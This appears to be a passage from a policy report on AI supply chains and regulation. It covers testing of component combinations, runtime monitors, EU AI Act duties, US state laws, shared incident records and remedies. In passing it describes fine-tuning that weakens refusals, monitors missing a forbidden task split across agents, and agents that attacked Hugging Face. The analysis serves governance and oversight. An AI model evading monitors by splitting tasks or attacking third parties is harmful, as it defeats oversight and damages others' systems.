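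An assessor could in principle avoid all this analysis by testing every combination of components. Suppose that a product has d kinds of component, with n versions of each, and uses at most one version of each kind at a time. Zhang and colleagues give a sum for the number of combinations that involve at least two kinds, which works out as

(1 + n)^d − 1 − d × n.

If a product can use up to three kinds of component, each optional and available in 10 versions, there are about 1,300 combinations to test. With 100 versions of each, there are about 1.03 million. With five kinds of component, one for each kind of transformation in the cascade, and 10 versions of each, there are about 161,000. Each update also requires more testing. If a product has 10 memories and 10 tools, one new prompt adds about 120 combinations.

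Testing only pairs requires far fewer tests. With three kinds of component and 10 versions of each, 100 well-chosen tests of the complete product can include every pair. But those tests would cover only a tenth of the 1,000 possible groups of three, and Zhang and colleagues found unsafe groups in which every pair was safe.

Each combination may also need more than one test run. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that researchers usually run these experiments only once because of the computing they require, and that two AI judges may disagree about whether the same answer is safe.

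Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of catching the 22 unsafe pairs in their banking tasks.

| Method | Unsafe pairs that still caused a failure | Extra test runs per update | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the whole harness again after each update | 6 | 1,200 | 77 seconds |
| Test only the behaviour that an update is likely to affect | 8 | 114 | 34 seconds |
| Check every action as the agent works | 1 | None reported | 104 seconds |
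| Check actions that involve a suspect combination | 2 | 82 | About 33 seconds |

Retesting the whole harness missed more than a quarter of the failures, because a test reveals an interaction only if one of its tasks triggers it. The last method, designed by Zhang and colleagues, keeps a map of components that might interact, updates the part of the map around each change, and checks any action that involves a combination on the map before the action takes effect. It needed to check only about a third of the agent's actions. Zhang and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, and 22 failures are too few to rank the best methods with confidence.

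Their monitor could also see every component, because all of them belonged to one harness. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* notes that a monitor able to read every agent's context could recognise a forbidden task split between several agents, but that the agents may belong to different organisations. In the workplace example, such a monitor would need to read the employer's message database, the outside service's reasons for its alarm and the instructions on the chatbot's server.

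## Who must inform whom, and attempts at a shared record

A monitor that covers several companies' components needs those companies' records, but most companies will share little unless a law or contract requires it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets out in unusual detail who must inform whom. It regulates AI products according to their risks, and foundation models, which it calls "general-purpose AI models", according to their capabilities. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an official timeline, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

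### What developers must tell product makers

Article 53 requires a developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to keep two sets of documents. One describes how the developer trained and tested the model, and authorities can ask to see it. The other is for companies that want to build the model into a product. This second set must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the wording in force since the July amendments. The developer must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

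The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the information product makers should receive from a model's developer: the model's intended tasks, its prohibited uses, the input formats it accepts, instructions for integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data. The developer must supply this without being asked. The furniture shop would learn a fair amount about the model behind its chatbot, although the developer may withhold trade secrets.

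Article 53 doesn't require the shop to tell the developer anything in return, such as that it has connected the model to a refund tool or how many customers use the chatbot. The article may improve the quality of products, but it does little to help anyone find out how many there are.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to write either set of documents if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption doesn't cover the most capable models.

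The European Commission (2025) published guidelines on who counts as a model's provider, the Act's word for the company that bears these duties. A developer that uploads its model to a site like Hugging Face remains the provider, so the site does not take on the duties. If a developer outside the EU clearly forbids use of its model in the EU, and another company sells a product containing the model there anyway, that company becomes the model's provider and has to document a model it didn't train.

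*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that the rules can also apply to models that a laboratory does not release. Under the guidelines, a company counts as placing a model on the market if it uses the model in internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights in the EU.

### Extra duties for the most capable models

The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the definition reprinted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* describes as a risk specific to highly capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can be "propagated at scale across the value chain". The law presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold,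 or of learning that it will.

A developer may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but not that its safeguards have removed the risk. The Commission regards safeguards as part of the developer's continuing duties, not as a reason to reclassify the model. This is sensible in a supply chain, where fine-tuning can weaken those safeguards.

Article 55 requires these developers to do four things:

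- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including those that come from its use
- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the machines that hold it against theft and attack.

The duty to assess risks from use is hard to meet because much of that use takes place in products the developer can't see. The duty also covers only the developer's own model. If ten models can all help with the same attack, Article 55 doesn't require any of their developers to estimate the combined effect.

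Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, that X signed only the safety chapter, and that Meta did not sign. The code is voluntary, but Meta must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

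The duties for model developers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's first large step was to send requests for information in late August to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. It was still reviewing the replies in October, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which notes that a request does not imply a breach. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has also opened a channel through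 which product makers can report developers they suspect of breaking the rules. A product maker whose supplier sends no documentation can therefore complain to the Commission.

### The one-third rule

When a product maker fine-tunes a model, it isn't obvious who should answer for the result. The Act itself does not settle this. The European Commission decided that a company becomes the provider of a model it has modified only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, it uses computing power:

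training compute of the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model.

For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 1 × 10²⁵. A company that exceeds it must document its own changes and the new training data, but not the whole model. The original model in this example used more than 10²⁵ operations, so it presumably has systemic risk. The company would therefore also take on all the duties in Article 55, including notification, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains.

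If a product maker neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the developer used, and the original model has systemic risk, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. In this example, a developer that didn't disclose its training compute would make the threshold three times as strict for its customers.

The table applies the rule to several changes to the same model.

| Change to a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Extra training compute | Above 1 × 10²⁵? |
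|---|---|---|
| A new system prompt, harness or set of tools | None | No |
| Averaging its weights with those of a sister model | Almost none | No |
| Fine-tuning with 1% of the original compute | 3 × 10²³ | No |
| Further training with 40% of the original compute | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, so most product makers would be at least 30 times below the threshold. The Commission intended this, because it wants companies to build on existing models without a heavy burden. It expects few modifications to qualify now, though more may qualify as companies spend more on them.

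The Commission argues for a relative threshold because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so an absolute threshold would treat modifiers of large models more harshly. A relative threshold is also easy to apply if the compute used for the original model and for the modification are both known, whereas a test of "significant change" would not be.

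But compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes the risk. Qi and colleagues made commercial models less likely to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning them on a small amount of harmless data, and GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 37 points with no new training. The European Commission could still treat such a change as significant, since the one-third figure is only indicative and its guidelines are not binding. But a product maker would have little reason to expect this, because the Commission tells companies that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

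### Duties for high-risk products

The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI products, such as software that helps employers choose among job applicants. Article 25 determines who is responsible for such a product when several companies are involved. A company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk product, modifies one substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary product so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that buys a general office assistant and uses it to rank applicants could become the provider of a high-risk product.

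The original provider is then no longer responsible for that product but must help the new provider. The July amendments made this duty more specific. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, the help includes technical documents, information on "known limitations and failure modes", and access for testing. This comes close to the lists of general faults that McDermid and colleagues want developers to pass on. But the original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk one, so sellers of general assistants have a reason to say this in their terms.

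Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk product to agree in writing with the suppliers of its models, tools and other components on what information and access they will give. This requirement exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, which would help small product makers that have no power to negotiate with a large developer.

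The amendments postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as machinery. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the delay gives time to prepare the technical standards and other support that companies need. For at least 16 months, the Commission can fine a model's developer while the high-risk rules place no duties on companies that use the model to screen job applicants. Those companies already have some duties. Since August 2026, for example, chatbot users must be told that they are not dealing with a human.

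### California, New York and Illinois

American states have concentrated on the developers of foundation models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar in scope.

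Neither law imposes duties on an ordinary product maker, such as a shop that rents a model or a start-up that builds a harness around one, however risky the product. But California's definition counts later fine-tuning towards the 10²⁶ operations, so a company that heavily modifies another's frontier model is arguably covered. California's threshold is also ten times the EU's, so the model in the one-third example would be classed as having systemic risk in the EU but would fall outside California's law.

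*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites Illinois's SB 2203 as one of several bills that followed the EU in regulating the uses of AI. Such bills can apply to businesses that use AI products as well as the companies that make them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan use a Texas bill, HB 1709, to show how far such rules can extend. The bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans, health care and other services. They argue that a company advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the ad. This is a reading of one draft, and legislators could define a "decision" more narrowly. Still, a law that reaches every use would collect far more information than a law covering a few developers, and much of it would be about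 harmless uses.

### Whom should new rules bind?

A company that modifies a model can undo the original developer's safety work, yet most rules for foundation models apply to that developer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025, Cambridge University Press) compares three responses. It uses "downstream developers" to mean anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise changes someone else's model, including by building a harness.

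| Option | Main advantage | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate downstream developers directly | An authority can act against the company that created the risk | They are too many and too varied to supervise, and the costs fall hardest on small firms |
| Make the original developer reduce the risk of modifications | It covers a few companies with money and expertise | The developer can't foresee every change, and can't control copies of an open-weight model |
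| Add no new rules, but issue guidance and rely on courts | It is cheap, and courts can deal with harms that nobody predicted | Firms may ignore the guidance, and victims can rarely prove what went wrong inside a model |

The number of companies is a serious obstacle to direct regulation. Williams and colleagues note that the number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from more than 1,000 in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Not all of them will have modified a model, but an authority would need to find out which ones had.

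Rules for the original developer have less obvious drawbacks. A developer that is liable for modifications may forbid them, or keep its customers' conversations for long periods to prove that it monitors use of the model. A company could also avoid a ban on training with certain data by setting up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning.

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance now, and duties on the original developer whenever a government regulates foundation models. They would regulate companies that modify these models only if harm continues. The rules would then cover only companies that knowingly alter a regulated model's safeguards significantly, or that have other reasons to think they have created an unacceptable risk. These companies would register with an authority and show that the risk is acceptable.

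This test would catch someone who uses little computing power to remove a model's refusals, whom the one-third rule would miss. It would probably not catch a company that weakens them by accident, as in Qi and colleagues' experiment, because the company would have no reason to suspect it had done so. Williams and colleagues also found few verified cases in which a modified model caused harm, partly because reports of misuse rarely record whether anyone had modified the model. Without better records, it is hard to say whether harm has continued.

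#### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying the law to companies according to their size, whatever models they make. Their sample wording would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced AI. They give OpenAI's o1-mini as a reason to distrust thresholds based on training compute. It beat many larger models at mathematics and programming, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

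The proposal for company-wide rules suits several problems in AI supply chains. A developer might have one model that is a capable agent but cannot provide dangerous information about biology, and a weaker model that can. The danger would come from using them together, and a rule applied to each model separately could miss it. A company-wide rule could also require regular reports on everything the company trains, stores or deploys, so nobody would have to decide whether an update, a fine-tuned version or a new harness counts as a new model.

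A company might try to escape by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few firms.

The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities could spread to models well behind the frontier, whose makers spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan take this seriously and admit they have no very good answer. They argue that the largest developers would still need their own rules, since new kinds of risk are likely to appear there first. That argument is persuasive for those risks, but as a way to address total risk, rules for the largest developers leave out most product makers, everyone who runs an open-weight model privately, and small testing companies like Irregular.

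California's SB 53 combines the two approaches by using both a model's training compute and a company's revenue. Before it passed, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested that a mixed rule could be a sensible intermediate step.

### Five sources for a shared record

Estimating expected harm requires knowing how many deployments there are, how often harmful events occur and how severe they are. The chance of a very bad year also depends on which products share components. Each of the following sources could supply some of this information.

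| Source | What it supplies | Who runs it now | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventories of components | Dependence | Product makers and suppliers, mostly by choice | Reveals suppliers to competitors and weak points to attackers |
| Registers of AI systems | Number of products, but not of users | Researchers, model-sharing sites and, for high-risk products, the EU | Paperwork for small firms |
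| Incident reports | Severity, and part of the rate | The EU's AI Office, US states and volunteers | May expose victims, or flaws that nobody has repaired |
| Checks on API customers | Number of customers and their stated purposes | Developers and hosts, separately | Collects identities and encourages surveillance |
| Access for outside researchers | Rate, and dependence between models | Developers, at their discretion, and some authorities | Risks leaks of conversations, trade secrets or weights |

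The idea of an **inventory** comes from ordinary software, where a "bill of materials" lists every component of a program. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have entries for AI models and datasets. The furniture shop's list would name the model and its version, the host, the filter and the refund tool. If the developer announced a fault, the shop could check within minutes whether its product was affected.

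The list is only as complete as what suppliers disclose. It would show that two products use the same filter, but not that the filter company trained its classifier on the same model the shop rents, unless the company disclosed it. A list drawn up in advance also can't include the tools an agent chooses as it works. Attackers could use a public collection of such lists to find products that contain a newly discovered flaw, so companies may prefer to show their lists only to customers and authorities.

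**Registers** serve the simplest purpose, which is to count the products that exist. Stanford's Ecosystem Graphs and the map by Cen and colleagues are registers of a kind, but they rely on what companies have made public. The AI Act provides for an EU database of high-risk products. Under the 2024 Act, entries must give a product's purpose and the data it uses, but there is no separate field for the underlying foundation model. An assessor could use the database to count recruitment programs, but not to find out how many would fail together because they share a model.

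Incident reports are the main source of information on severity. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. These deadlines help only after a developer learns of an incident, and OpenAI took a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The volunteer-run AI Incident Database relies largely on news reports, so it overrepresents harms that journalists find interesting.

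Calculating an incident rate requires knowing how much a product is used as well as how many incidents it causes. Suppose one chatbot causes 12 reported incidents in 12 million conversations, and another causes 3 in 300,000. The second has a quarter as many incidents but ten times the rate, so someone who sees only the reports would investigate the wrong product first.

Reports can also show dependence if they name the components involved. The four developers took seven weeks to disclose the incidents in Irregular's tests, and outsiders could connect the incidents because the announcements or news reports named Irregular. A reporting form with a standard field for shared suppliers would make such connections easier to find.

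**Checks on customers**, often called "know your customer" checks after a banking practice, happen before a developer or host gives a company access to its API. They can show who is using a model and for what stated purpose. Williams and colleagues include them among the duties a law could place on developers. The checks would not cover open-weight copies, and a routing service with many users may look like a single customer.

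Stricter identity checks might have let Anthropic keep Claude Fable 5 available to some users when the US government ordered it to block foreign nationals. But every user would have had to prove their nationality to a private company.

**Outside researchers** can measure rates that companies have not published, or check those they have. METR's study of the agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on records from OpenAI. Kim and colleagues measured shared errors in hundreds of models from public test results. The Commission can now evaluate models itself, with advice from a panel of 60 independent experts. Researchers would need conversation records to find out how often products cause harm in real use, but those records contain private information. Summaries like those from Anthropic's Clio could reduce this privacy problem, though they tend to leave out the rarest cases.

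#### Joining the records

The five sources are much more useful together. Suppose that a register lists 400 products built on one version of a model, and that inventories show 150 of them can make payments. The hosts report 60 million requests a year from those 150, and incident reports describe 30 wrong payments, at an average of €2,000. All these numbers are invented. The rate is

30 ÷ 60,000,000 = 0.5 wrong payments per million requests,

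and the expected harm is 60,000,000 × 0.0000005 × €2,000 = €60,000 a year. If people report only one wrong payment in ten, the true figure is €600,000. If 27 of the 30 reports name the same payment tool, the assessor also knows that the products are not failing independently.

No single source could have produced that result. The calculation also works only if every record uses the same name for the same version of the model, which is difficult when a developer doesn't disclose how it numbers versions. A standard set of names wouldn't reveal trade secrets or personal data, so it may be the easiest improvement to make.

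A combined record would attract attackers more than the separate records would, because it would show which banks use which model, which tools can move their money, and which faults have already been exploited. An authority could keep the records separate and combine them only to answer a particular question, but this would slow its answers in an emergency.

### Who can put things right?

People who have been harmed need a remedy as well as a record. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four kinds. Recourse stops the harm, repair restores the person to their earlier position, reparation compensates them, and prevention keeps the harm from happening again. Each remedy must be technically and legally possible, and either the companies involved must agree to it or someone must be able to compel them.

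They apply this to an invented hospital. One company runs the electronic patient records, a second supplies software that transcribes doctors' speech into them, and a third supplies a model that uses the records to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The speech company releases an update that is better overall but worse at transcribing certain medical terms spoken in some accents. The records become less accurate, the sepsis model misses high-risk patients, and several hospitals stop using the model.

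The sepsis company loses customers even though its model hasn't changed. It may not know the speech company exists, and the speech company may not know it has done any damage. Hopkins and colleagues compare what could happen under three market structures.

| Market | What becomes easier | What becomes harder |
|---|---|---|
| One company supplies the records and both models | Tracing the fault, repairing it and testing future updates | Dropping only the faulty part, or getting the company to admit fault and pay |
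| One company supplies both models, and another the records | Independent monitoring, because the records company can see changes in both models | Dropping one model, if the supplier sells them as a bundle |
| Each part comes from a separate company | Switching supplier and, once the cause is known, suing the right company | Finding the cause, because the companies may not know about one another |

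Switching suppliers may not help even in the most competitive market, because if the hospital buys a different sepsis model, the new one will use the same faulty records. The company best able to fix the fault doesn't always have the most reason to do so. A single large supplier could correct the speech software quickly, but might not bother if the fault affected only a few hospitals.

The example is a thought experiment, and Hopkins and colleagues do not measure how often any of these remedies succeeds. But it shows that concentration can help some remedies and hinder others, so a government that breaks up a large supplier to give customers more choice could make faults harder to trace.

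Victims can seek compensation in court, but they need evidence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product and allows courts to order companies to disclose relevant evidence. A patient would still need some idea of what to ask for. She knows that the hospital missed her sepsis, and perhaps that it used software, but the update to the speech software is not in her own records.

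The written agreements that Article 25 will require might not have revealed the update either. If the sepsis model counts as high-risk, its maker will need an agreement with the companies that supply its components. The speech company supplies nothing to the sepsis company. Its contract is with the hospital, and its text reaches the sepsis model only through the patient records. The sepsis company would learn of the change only if the hospital or the records company passed on the speech company's update notices, and someone would first have to realise that a speech program could affect a sepsis alarm.
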